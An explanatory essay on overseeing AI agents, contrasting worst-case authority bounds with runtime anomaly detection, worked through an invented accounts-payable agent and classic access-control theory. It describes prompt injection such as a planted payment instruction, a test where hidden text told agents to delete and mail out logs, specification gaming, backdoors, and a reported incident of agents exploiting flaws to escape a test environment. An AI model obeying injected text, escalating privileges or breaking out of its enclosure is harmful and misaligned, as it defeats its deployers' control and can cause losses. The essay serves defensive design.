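# Bounding AI agents at design time versus detecting unusual behaviour at runtime

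## Agents, their actions and two ways to oversee them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses actions, which software tools carry out. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or send money, then continue based on the result, sometimes with nobody watching. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much of this to allow and how to notice when it goes wrong.

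There are two broad ways to oversee an agent. Bounding means working out, before the agent starts, the worst it could do with the access it has, and cutting that access until the worst is tolerable. Anomaly detection means learning what the agent normally does and raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from that. Both ideas come from computer security and are decades older than language models. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked industry separately how to constrain an agent's access to the environment where it acts and how to monitor that environment for threats.

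### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments ("run this command in this folder").
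3. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model responds to the user without making another call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The model itself only ever produces text. Files change and money moves at step 3, in ordinary software, and ordinary software can refuse. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build a whole system around this gap: the model proposes an action, and the host application decides whether to execute it. (They are careful to add that their system offers no formal safety guarantee.)

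In step 4, whatever a tool returns goes into the prompt, so the text of a web page or a stranger's email reaches the model together with the user's instructions.

### An accounts assistant

Consider an invented agent that helps a company's finance team. It has four tools:

- one reads the email that suppliers send to the accounts mailbox;
- one looks up entries in the company's ledger;
- one pays invoices of up to £5,000 each, at most five in any rolling hour (any stretch of sixty minutes, wherever it begins);
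- one writes files to a folder that the finance team shares.

The payment service, a separate program that the agent cannot alter, checks both limits. In a typical run, someone asks the assistant to deal with the new invoices. The model calls the email tool, and the text of three invoices is added to the prompt. The model then looks up each invoice in the ledger, makes three payment calls, saves a summary in the shared folder and reports that it has finished.

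### Where an agent's authority comes from

The assistant has only four tools, but its action space (every action, with every argument, that its tools and credentials allow) is enormous. The payment tool accepts any amount from a penny to £5,000 and any account number. The folder tool accepts any text under any file name. Nearly all of these actions will never occur, and someone who knew the assistant only from its logs would not think of them.

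Much of what an agent can do depends on its credentials. These often allow more than the task needs, because the permissions in a mail system or database aren't designed around that task. For example, a login that lets the assistant read invoices might also let it send mail in the company's name. Network access can matter even more, because an agent that runs commands on a machine with an open connection can reach any other machine that responds.

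The limits may also cover less than they appear to. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Users can add other tools through outside servers, and those tools have to enforce their own restrictions. The servers can also change which tools they offer during a conversation, so someone who reviewed the configuration earlier may not know the agent's current action space.

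An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, either directly or through other programs and people that act on what it produces. This is wider than its action space. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on access control, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, we have to check whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that every mechanism that several users share is a possible path for information between those users.

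The shared folder is such a mechanism. If a nightly program loads suppliers' bank details from a spreadsheet in that folder, the assistant can redirect other people's payments by editing it. Nobody gave the assistant permission to do this, and the £5,000 limit does not apply, however large the payments are. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access, but conceded that they saw no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently. Indirect access looks more important for agents, because other people or programs use most of what an agent produces.

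### How harm comes about

The simplest source of harm is error. The model might misread £480.00 as £4,800, or pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that modifies files outside the user's intended task. In such a case, the agent had more access than the job required, and no attacker was involved.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input, such as an email or web page, that the agent obeys as if it came from its user. NIST calls it agent hijacking when an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent is likely to take in, so that the agent does something harmful. An email to the accounts assistant might contain, below a genuine-looking invoice, an instruction to pay £4,900 to a new account before doing anything else. The line between injection and ordinary fraud is blurry. An email that merely claims a supplier has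 changed banks is ordinary fraud, and it could fool a human clerk too. Injection adds the risk that the model treats the sender's text as an order when it should treat it as a claim to check.

The remaining source is a model that pursues something its user did not ask for. NIST's request covers uncompromised models that exhibit specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose) or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. For example, if the accounts assistant is told to reduce the number of unpaid invoices to zero, it might pay the ones that the company is disputing. NIST says in its announcement of the request that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". It also lists poisoned training data and deliberately planted backdoors, which put an outsider's aims into the model. NIST does not estimate how often each of these risks leads to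 harm.

All of these can reach the payment service as an identical request to send £4,900 to some account, which is a large part of why the choice of method matters. To cause harm, an agent must have the authority to do it and must behave in a way that uses that authority, so oversight can address either one. Government advice also separates the two. On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which covers privilege risks and behaviour risks under separate headings. CISA (2026), the American agency among the six, warned of privilege escalation and emergent behaviours when it announced the guidance.

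### Bounding and its origins

Bounding limits an agent's authority. Its oldest rule is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as giving every program and every user the smallest set of privileges the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The mechanism for enforcing such limits goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel assumed that a malicious user was already inside the system and could run any program he liked. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. This approach carries over easily to agents because it does not depend on guessing the user's intentions. If the payment service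 works as described, no more than £25,000 can leave through the payment tool in any rolling hour, whether the model is confused, hijacked or scheming.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report then compared a machine of the day, the HIS 635, with these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check for most of the operating system, including when the operating system was doing work for a user. The operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test in full, so they could not meet the requirements in the hardware's place. Half a century later, Codex's sandbox raises the same issue of incomplete coverage, since it applies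 to only one tool and the others must provide their own protection.

The report also questioned whether trial attacks can show that a system is secure. Hired attackers may find a flaw, but if they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. A bound needs an argument that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

### Anomaly detection and its origins

Anomaly detection monitors an agent's behaviour. It goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model, which rests on the hypothesis that people who break into a computer, or misuse it from inside, will use it abnormally. The system records what each user does, builds a statistical profile from those records, compares new activity with the profile and reports whatever does not fit. The model does not depend on any particular machine, weakness or type of attack, and many later detection systems built on it. Its great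 advantage is that defenders do not need to know in advance what an attack will look like. For an agent, the profile is a baseline, a statistical model of normal behaviour learned from the agent's own past or from similar agents. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful.

The accounts assistant's first payment to a new supplier is an anomaly even if the supplier is honest. A wrong payment may not be an anomaly if the supplier and the amount are both familiar.

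Saltzer and Schroeder had already considered relying on detecting break-ins instead of preventing them, which they called compromise recording. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers, but the damage will show. They thought the idea transferred badly to computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can alter the records. Denning's model partly addresses this problem because it can raise an alarm during the session, before the attacker has finished. It still needs records that the attacker cannot alter, and someone who responds in time.

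### Rules, detectors and reviewers

Bounding an agent at design time and detecting unusual behaviour at runtime are easy to confuse, partly because many of the mechanisms for both run at the same time. NIST's request groups data and tool restrictions with continuous monitoring as examples of controls at the agent system level.

A bound is worked out at design time, but something has to enforce it at runtime. In the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals*, a protection system defines who may do what, and a reference monitor enforces that definition. When the payment service refuses a sixth payment within the hour, it is enforcing a bound rather than detecting an anomaly. It compares a count with a limit that somebody fixed beforehand, and that limit would still be five if the assistant had averaged one payment a week. The service will refuse a sixth payment even at the end of the month,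 when it may be normal. Conversely, a £4,900 payment to an account the assistant has never paid before passes both limits, though a detector might well flag it.

The two methods are harder to tell apart if the limit of five was chosen by looking at last year's invoices and the detector is set to block every payment it flags as unusual, because both then draw on history and stop actions. The limit is still based on how much harm the company has decided it can accept, whereas the detector's threshold is based on what is usual, which may be dangerous or harmless.

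A model reviewer, by contrast, is a second model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and judges whether they are acceptable. It judges them against a standard, such as a written policy or the user's original request, and needs no baseline. A reviewer could read the supplier's email, find that nothing in the ledger matches the invoice and flag the payment, even if the assistant had paid a hundred similar invoices. It could also approve something the assistant had never done before, because the user plainly asked for it.

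This makes a reviewer more discerning than a payment limit and often more relevant than a detector. But its judgement can be wrong, and its input may also contain the injected text that misled the agent. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on tool use for the argument that model-based safeguards are not enough by themselves where the stakes are high. If the company requires the reviewer's approval before each payment, fewer bad payments will probably go through. The worst case stays at £25,000 an hour, because a worst-case calculation has to allow for a reviewer that approves everything.

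## What a worst-case bound claims

A worst-case bound is a limit on harm that holds for every behaviour of the agent, given stated assumptions about its surroundings. One such bound on the accounts assistant is that no more than £25,000 can leave through its payment tool in any rolling hour.

### The definition

The definition needs five ingredients:

- A state *s* describes everything about the surrounding systems that matters for the harm in question. For the accounts assistant, this includes the time, the payments so far and the contents of the shared folder. The starting state is *s₀*.
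- *A(s)* is the set of actions that the agent's tools and credentials permit in state *s*. Once the assistant has made five payments within the hour, *A(s)* contains no payments.
- *Next(s, a)* is the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. There may be several, because a payment can succeed or fail and new email can arrive in the meantime.
- *R* is the reachable set, meaning all the states that some sequence of the agent's actions could bring about. It contains *s₀*, and whenever it contains a state *s* it also contains every state in *Next(s, a)* for every action *a* in *A(s)*. It contains nothing else.
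- *h* is a harm function, which gives each state a number, such as a sum of money lost.

The worst-case bound *B* is then the largest harm anywhere in the reachable set:

*B* = max *h(s)* over all *s* in *R*

For harm within a fixed period, *R* includes only the states that the agent can reach before the period ends.

This definition places no conditions on the language model, which can be any rule for picking an action from *A(s)*. The rule may depend on everything the model has processed, involve chance or follow an attacker's instructions. Each step still leads from one state in *R* to another, so the harm never exceeds *B*. Nobody has to know the model's goals or how its developer trained it, and the bound still holds if the company switches to a different model.

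*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies the same reasoning to probabilities. Baheri and Wei put a filter between the model and its tools that permits only certain actions in each state, then calculate the highest probability of an unsafe outcome for any model acting through the filter. They tested one such filter in a small file-system sandbox with seven controllers, six of them based on Qwen2.5 language models. In some runs, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of runs ended in an unsafe state, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did, even though they had built the filter from a scripted agent's logs and had not adjusted it for the language models.

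Someone still has to choose the harm function *h*, and a poor choice can hide real harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm as a fall in the deployer's utility caused by one of the agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. A harm function that counted only the user's losses might score the removal as zero or even as a benefit.

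### The accounts assistant over 24 hours

Let *h* be the money that has left through the payment tool in 24 hours. The tool allows at most five payments an hour, so it allows at most 120 in 24 hours. Each payment is at most £5,000, so *h* is at most £600,000. An agent that makes five maximum payments every hour would reach this figure exactly.

The worst case depends on the exact wording of the limit. If the payment service counts payments per clock hour, resetting at 15:00, 16:00 and so on, an agent could make five payments at 14:59 and five more at 15:00, sending £50,000 in about two minutes. A 24-hour period that starts at 14:30 includes parts of 25 clock hours, so the limit allows 125 payments in that period.

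| Period | Limit per rolling hour | Limit per clock hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any 60 minutes | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| A 24-hour day from midnight | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Any 24 hours | £600,000 | £625,000 |

The difference is small over a full day, but the worst case doubles over an hour, which matters if the company is relying on someone to notice and stop the agent quickly.

### Permissions, expected loss and blast radius

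A worst-case bound has to cover an agent's whole authority, including the effects it can cause through other programs. A list of permissions shows only what the agent can do directly. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, draws this distinction for ordinary programs. In an example from Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006), a program called Alice has permission to write to a system's password file, and another called Bob does not. If Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for, Bob has authority to write to the file too, even though Bob has no permission to do so. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), later proposed formal definitions of both terms. A full bound for the accounts assistant therefore has to include the payments it could redirect through the shared folder and the nightly program.

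Expected loss, unlike a worst-case bound, requires probabilities. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates expected loss as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how widely people feel the harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an attacker takes over the accounts assistant and steals the full £600,000, and that otherwise nothing goes wrong. The expected loss is £60 a day. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is £6,000 a day, while the worst-case bound is still £600,000. The company may have no good way to tell which probability is right.

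Expected loss is probably the better guide for setting an insurance premium or deciding which of ten agents to fix first. It's less reassuring when a single loss would be ruinous. The same work argues that for irreversible harm, neither reviewing actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for removing the agent's ability to cause the harm.

"Blast radius" is the everyday term closest to a worst-case bound, but practitioners use it for several different quantities. Kang (2025), in a talk for Amazon's cloud business AWS, defined it as the maximum impact that might be sustained in a system failure, which seems equivalent to a worst-case bound. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) measures impact as a share of the workload. If a service is split into ten independent cells and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. This measure is useful for outages,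 but the 90% figure holds only if the failure stays in one cell, and it doesn't show how severely the other 10% of requests are affected.

For agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses nested restrictions to limit the damage any single action can do. By that measure, the accounts assistant's payment tool has a blast radius of £5,000, less than one per cent of its worst case over a day. Other definitions include what an agent can do through other agents. One agent's radius quadruples in a worked example in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), from about 0.055 to about 0.219 on the theory's own scale, when the calculation includes its influence on other agents. Anyone who quotes a blast radius should therefore also give the unit of harm, the time period and whether indirect effects count.

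### Soundness and tightness

A bound is sound if the true worst case never exceeds it, and tight if it is close to the true worst case. Suppose the company's account holds only £200,000, with no overdraft and no money coming in. The assistant can then pay out at most £200,000 in a day, so the bound of £600,000 is still sound, but it is not tight because it is three times the true worst case.

In practice, people often can't calculate *R* exactly, so they use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The extra states can make the bound too high, but never too low. Leaving out a reachable state is much more dangerous, because it may be the one with the worst outcome. The same is true of Baheri and Wei's method, which needs a list of the states that each tool call could lead to. Adding an impossible state to the list only makes the result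 more cautious, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei also measured how much their cautious bound overstates the risk, using a toy environment where they could calculate the risk exactly. An agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with a forbidden block in the middle, and its moves sometimes slip. With their filter in place, they certified that the chance of entering the block was at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. For the same filter, the certified figure fell from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000, because more data left less uncertainty to allow for.

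A less cautious method, also tried in the file-system sandbox, treated the estimates from the logs as exact. The logs came from a competent agent that had never done anything dangerous, so the method gave the dangerous routes a probability of zero and certified that there was no risk. An adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment. The certificate was unsound, but nothing in the apparently excellent result showed this.

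Learning more about the systems around an agent can tighten a bound without making it unsound. Miller and Shapiro describe a bound that uses only the arrangement of permissions and treats every program as hostile. It can reliably show that an outcome is impossible, but otherwise shows only that the outcome might be possible. Under this bound, the accounts assistant is assumed to be able to redirect everything the company pays its suppliers, perhaps £9 million a month. Suppose someone then reads the nightly program and finds that it rejects any change of bank details without a manager's approval, which is stored somewhere the assistant can't write. The tighter bound then rules out redirecting the £9 million that way. It depends on the nightly program continuing to work as it does, but still assumes nothing about the model. How much of this analysis a computer can do, and with how much effort,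 depends on the system.

### What every bound assumes

Every bound assumes that the tools do what their documentation describes. Suppose the assistant is limited to five payments an hour and has made four when two more requests arrive at the same moment. If the payment service checks both before recording either, it will approve both, and the assistant will make six payments. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system for controlling what agents may do and proves that it prevents prohibited combinations of actions. The proof requires the system to admit requests one at a time, which rules out this kind of error. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn of a related problem with cached permissions, which is that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

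A bound also assumes that the agent's enclosure (its sandbox, network rules and credentials) holds whatever the agent does inside. If the assistant can break into the payment service and change the limits, the £600,000 figure is no longer a valid bound. This is a serious concern for agents that are good at finding software flaws. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out of their test environment. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) concludes that the agents were limited by the boundary that could be enforced, rather than the one their operator intended.

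Finally, a bound assumes that the analysis included every path by which the agent could reach a resource. The easiest to miss are transitive paths, which run through a service or person the agent can influence. The agencies' guidance includes a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to trust its output, so its authority grows without any change to its permissions. Miller and Shapiro deliberately leave out covert channels, where programs communicate through side effects not designed for communication. A bound that omits these channels may still hold for the payments an agent can make but understate the secrets it can leak.

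These are all claims about the agent's surroundings, which people can inspect and test more easily than a model's intentions, but testing has limits here too. Baheri and Wei's method assumes that the state records everything that affects what happens next. Their statistical test of this assumption detected when they removed an important fact from the state, but they point out that it can only show that a description of the state is inadequate, not prove that one is adequate. A wrong assumption can also make a bound wrong by any amount, since a missing path could lead to a petty-cash account or to the whole payroll.

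### Harms that are hard to bound

The definition handles many small acts well, provided that the state keeps a running total. A limit of £5,000 per payment achieves little by itself, because an agent can make thousands of payments. Even with the hourly limit, the worst case grows with time, to £4.2 million in a week and £219 million in a year. An overall cap would stop this growth.

Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of actions rather than their total. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records what the agent has done during the session and blocks prohibited combinations. He tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were already compromised. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to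 zero. The guarantee covers only listed combinations and holds only if an attacker can't split the attack between sessions.

Suppose the company lets the assistant send email, and the assistant tells a customer that an unsafe product is safe. The email tool worked as intended. An access bound can limit how many messages the assistant sends and to whom, but the harm depends on their content. Checking every possible message is infeasible because, as *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

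A sound analysis can avoid this by assuming every message is as harmful as possible. Somebody then has to estimate how harmful a message could be, which is not a question about access. Muruaga explicitly excludes the question of whether a single authorised action is the right one, and calls this "the alignment boundary".

The accounts assistant might write in its summary that a dispute over an £80,000 invoice has been settled. If the finance manager believes it and pays the invoice by hand, the money never passes through the assistant's payment tool. This is Miller's example with a person in Alice's place. If the manager does whatever the summary recommends, the assistant effectively has the manager's full authority.

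Assuming that the recipient will do the worst thing they can is sound but gives a very large bound. The alternative is to assume that the manager always checks with the supplier before paying, but an assumption about a busy person is much less reliable than one about a payment service. It seems better to limit the manager's authority as well, for example by requiring a second signature above £20,000, and to report the remaining human risk separately, because the £600,000 figure does not cover it.

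### Are bounds either vacuous or crippling?

Critics can object that any valid bound on a useful agent will be too high to be informative, and that lowering it will stop the agent from doing its job. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible". They imagine an agent instructed to simulate another program and to delete the system's root directory only if that program finishes. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish, so none can determine whether an arbitrary agent will attempt something forbidden.

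The proof is about predicting what a particular agent will do, which a worst-case bound does not require. If the software around the model refuses to delete the root directory, the directory is safe whether or not the simulated program finishes. If the software allows the deletion, the bound includes it. Shi and colleagues make a stronger point, which is that a permitted action can have both harmless and harmful uses. An agent that may read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. A sound bound must include the harmful use, so it may be very high for an agent with access to somebody's whole mailbox.

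Lowering a bound can make an agent less useful. Baheri and Wei note that a filter which permits nothing except stopping is "safe and useless". Muruaga's restrictions reduced the usefulness of agents on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Baheri and Wei's filter had a negligible effect in the file-system sandbox, where it forbade 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action and a competent agent still succeeded 99% of the time. That was a simple environment with a handful of tools, so Muruaga's figures are probably a better guide to what a company should expect.

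How much an agent loses when its authority is reduced depends largely on how much of that authority it was using. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives the names of two files, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files that are already open and needs access to nothing else. Both commands produce the same copy, but the worst case for `cat` is much smaller. Similarly, if the accounts assistant normally pays about twelve invoices a day, averaging £800, a daily cap of £20,000 would cut its worst case by a factor of thirty and rarely block normal payments. A manager could raise the cap at the end of the month.

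The objection is much stronger for agents with open-ended jobs. If a research agent has to run arbitrary code and use the open internet, a sound bound may include everything its credentials can reach and much that they can't. Cutting off the internet might make the agent useless. The bound is still worth knowing, because the company then knows that it is relying on the model to behave well, or on someone to stop the model in time.

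## When the worst case can be computed

Finding the worst case means working out what access an agent could gain, what further access that would give it, and so on. A computer can do this in seconds for some systems, but no algorithm can do it reliably for others.

### Systems that no algorithm can settle

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes access control as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

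They then asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. For the accounts assistant, this might be the right to change the payment limits. They proved that the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind.

The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next square. A subject's rights over itself show which symbol is on its square and whether the machine is reading it. Each command carries out one step of the machine's program, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A special right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether that will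 happen, so none can tell for every table whether the right will appear.

This is a bigger problem for bounding than the similar argument by Shi and colleagues, because it concerns the systems around the agent rather than the agent's choices. Still, Harrison and colleagues stressed that people might be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a restricted class of systems.

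They found two such classes. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be answered with a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm can take exponentially long. Real computers can hold only a limited number of files and programs, so the question is decidable for them in principle, though not necessarily easy to answer.

In the other class, each command makes only one change. For any one system of this kind, an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time, so the running time usually stays manageable as the table grows. But creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes, so no single command in this class can do both. Harrison and colleagues admitted that the class was too restricted to model interesting systems.

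The question is undecidable even for monotonic systems, in which nothing is ever removed, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It becomes decidable if each command in such a system also checks only one condition, according to another set of slides, *Decidability* (2014). The power to create new subjects and objects is therefore enough by itself to make the question undecidable, if the commands are sufficiently flexible.

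### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this result. It replaces the freely chosen commands with four fixed rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws the system as a graph, with subjects and objects as nodes and rights as labelled arrows between them. The rules are:

- A subject with the "take" right over a node can take any right that the node has.
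- A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject has.
- A subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- A subject can give up any of its rights.

If every node is a subject, one node can obtain a right that another has if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way each arrow points. For example, suppose Alice can grant rights to Bob but can't take any from him, and Bob has a right she wants. Alice creates a new object and gives Bob the right to grant rights to it. Bob grants his right to the object, and Alice takes it from there.

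Looking for a chain is much easier than simulating an arbitrary computer. Lipton and Snyder published an algorithm for this case in 1977, and Jones, Lipton and Snyder covered graphs that also contain passive objects, such as files. Both algorithms run in linear time, so doubling the nodes and arrows in a company's graph roughly doubles the time the check takes.

Take-grant allows unlimited creation and is still tractable. A new node starts with no rights and is connected to the rest of the graph only through its creator, so it can't join two separate parts of the graph.

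The test assumes that everyone cooperates. In the example, Bob has to hand over his right. Snyder also analysed theft, in which nobody who holds the right at the start is willing to grant it. Theft is possible only if the thief can get the take right over one of the holders. For a worst-case bound, full cooperation seems the better assumption, because a program that acts on an agent's output may help the agent without anyone having decided to.

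### Adding consequences until nothing new appears

Take-grant is one case where reach is easy to compute. A more general case is a system with a fixed list of things an agent might gain, where the agent never loses anything it has gained and gaining one thing never prevents it from gaining another. The calculation then has three steps:

1. List everything the agent can do at the start.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all on the list, and add its result.
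3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.

If there are 1,000 things the agent might gain, at most 1,000 passes can add anything. The order doesn't matter, because nothing on the list can stop a later rule from applying. Without this property, someone might have to consider each of the roughly 10³⁰¹ combinations separately.

Real agents lose access when passwords expire, approvals get used up or administrators withdraw permissions. The question then becomes a planning problem, in which a computer looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a standard version where each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. A postcondition can make something true or false.

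He showed that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. The plan may have to undo earlier steps and repeat them, so it can be exponentially long. If actions never make anything false, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are facts to make true. But the problem is still NP-complete if some actions require a fact to be false. A proposed plan can then be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. For example, suppose the assistant can edit a spreadsheet only while no audit is open, and can obtain a password only by opening an audit. To do both, it has to edit the spreadsheet first, because it can't close the audit once it's open. If no action requires a fact to be false either, the problem takes only polynomial time, and the three steps above solve it.

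### Ignoring deletions

The easiest way to deal with lost access is to assume that the agent keeps everything it ever gains, and to drop any condition that requires something to be absent. Every sequence of actions that works in the real system still works in this simplified one and leaves the agent with at least as much access, so the analysis over-approximates the reachable set.

This can overstate the harm. Suppose a manager gives the assistant a single-use code that can either raise a payment limit or change a supplier's bank details. The simplified calculation counts both actions as possible, although the code permits only one. The analyst can check such cases by hand, but shouldn't treat the calculated result as proof that the harm is possible. Miller and Shapiro describe this kind of mistake in the history of capability systems, where a program needs an unforgeable reference to an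 object to use it. Earlier analysts had considered only the arrangement of permissions and "proven" that such systems could not revoke access.

Ignoring deletions can also hide harm that consists of losing something. If the assistant destroys a backup, the analyst needs to record "backup destroyed" as something the action adds to the list. Otherwise the calculation will show that the backup is still there.

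Harrison and colleagues made a related mistake in their proof about systems where each command makes one change: they assumed that deletions could not matter. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found the error thirty years later, after several textbooks had copied it. The original definition of a leak compares a cell with its contents immediately before the change, so removing a right and putting it back counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and argued for comparing the cell with its contents in the starting table instead.

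*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (2026) describes the simplified problem as NP-complete, which is true of deciding whether the agent can reach a goal within a given number of actions. Bylander's polynomial result applies to deciding whether the agent can reach the goal at all, which is usually enough for a bound.

### The accounts assistant and the nightly job

Suppose the accounts assistant's company has a job that runs at 2 a.m. with administrator rights and executes every script in the shared folder. Perhaps someone set it up years ago to tidy old files. The analyst writes down these rules:

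- Anyone who can write to the shared folder can run code as the nightly job.
- Anyone who can run code as the nightly job can administer the company's server.
- An administrator can read the bank key, a secret that the payment service uses to identify itself to the bank.
- Anyone who has the bank key can pay any amount to any account.
- An administrator who also has the backup password can destroy the backups.

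The calculation then goes as follows:

| Pass | Added to the list |
|---|---|
| Start | Read supplier email, look up the ledger, make payments within the limits, write to the shared folder |
| 1 | Run code as the nightly job |
| 2 | Administer the server |
| 3 | Read the bank key |
| 4 | Pay any amount to any account |
| 5 | Nothing |

The rule about backups never applies, because the assistant has no way to get the backup password.

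The payment service still refuses a sixth payment within the hour, but the assistant no longer needs to use it. If the company's accounts hold £3 million, with no overdraft and no money coming in, the worst case over 24 hours rises from £600,000 to £3 million. The old limit holds until 2 a.m., so someone may have time to notice a strange script in the folder.

Numeric limits need separate treatment because a calculation that ignores deletions would assume the hourly allowance never runs out. The analyst uses the list to find every way the assistant could send money, then adds up the most each one allows. At the start, the payment tool is the only way, and it allows £600,000 in 24 hours. By the fourth pass, there is a way limited only by the money in the accounts.

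To fix this, the company could move the job's scripts to a folder that only administrators can write to. The first rule then no longer applies, the calculation stops after one pass and the worst case is £600,000 again. The company does not have to change the assistant's tools, its instructions or the model.

### Assuming that one service is compromised

This figure still relies on every service working as intended. An agent might break into one, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. To allow for this, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each service that the agent can send input to, each time adding control of that one service to the starting list. The largest result is the worst case with one compromised service.

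Harrison and colleagues recommended something like the reverse, which was to delete from the table any subjects that the owner trusted not to pass on a right before testing whether that right could leak. Otherwise the answer would often be a trivial yes, because the owner could always give the right away. This makes sense for deciding whether to share a file, but it is less suitable for finding the worst an agent could do, because the agent may be able to take over a program that everybody trusts.

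Suppose the assistant can send input to four services after the repair. The ledger controls a payment run that uses its own bank login every Friday to pay up to £400,000 of listed invoices. The protected folder for the nightly job's scripts is on the same file server as the shared folder.

| Service assumed compromised | What the assistant gains | Worst case over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | £600,000 |
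| Mail server | Reading and forging email | £600,000 |
| Ledger | Control of the Friday payment run | £1,000,000 |
| File server | Control of the nightly job's scripts | £3,000,000 |
| Payment service | The bank key | £3,000,000 |

The table counts only payments that need no human help, so it leaves out what someone might do after reading a forged email.

The repair is weaker than it looked because it relies on the file server to protect the scripts. The company could make the nightly job reject any script without an administrator's digital signature, and keep the signing key on another machine. A compromised file server would then add nothing to the £600,000. The company could also ask the bank to cap payments made with the payment service's key at £700,000 in any 24 hours. That would leave the ledger as the worst case, at £1,000,000.

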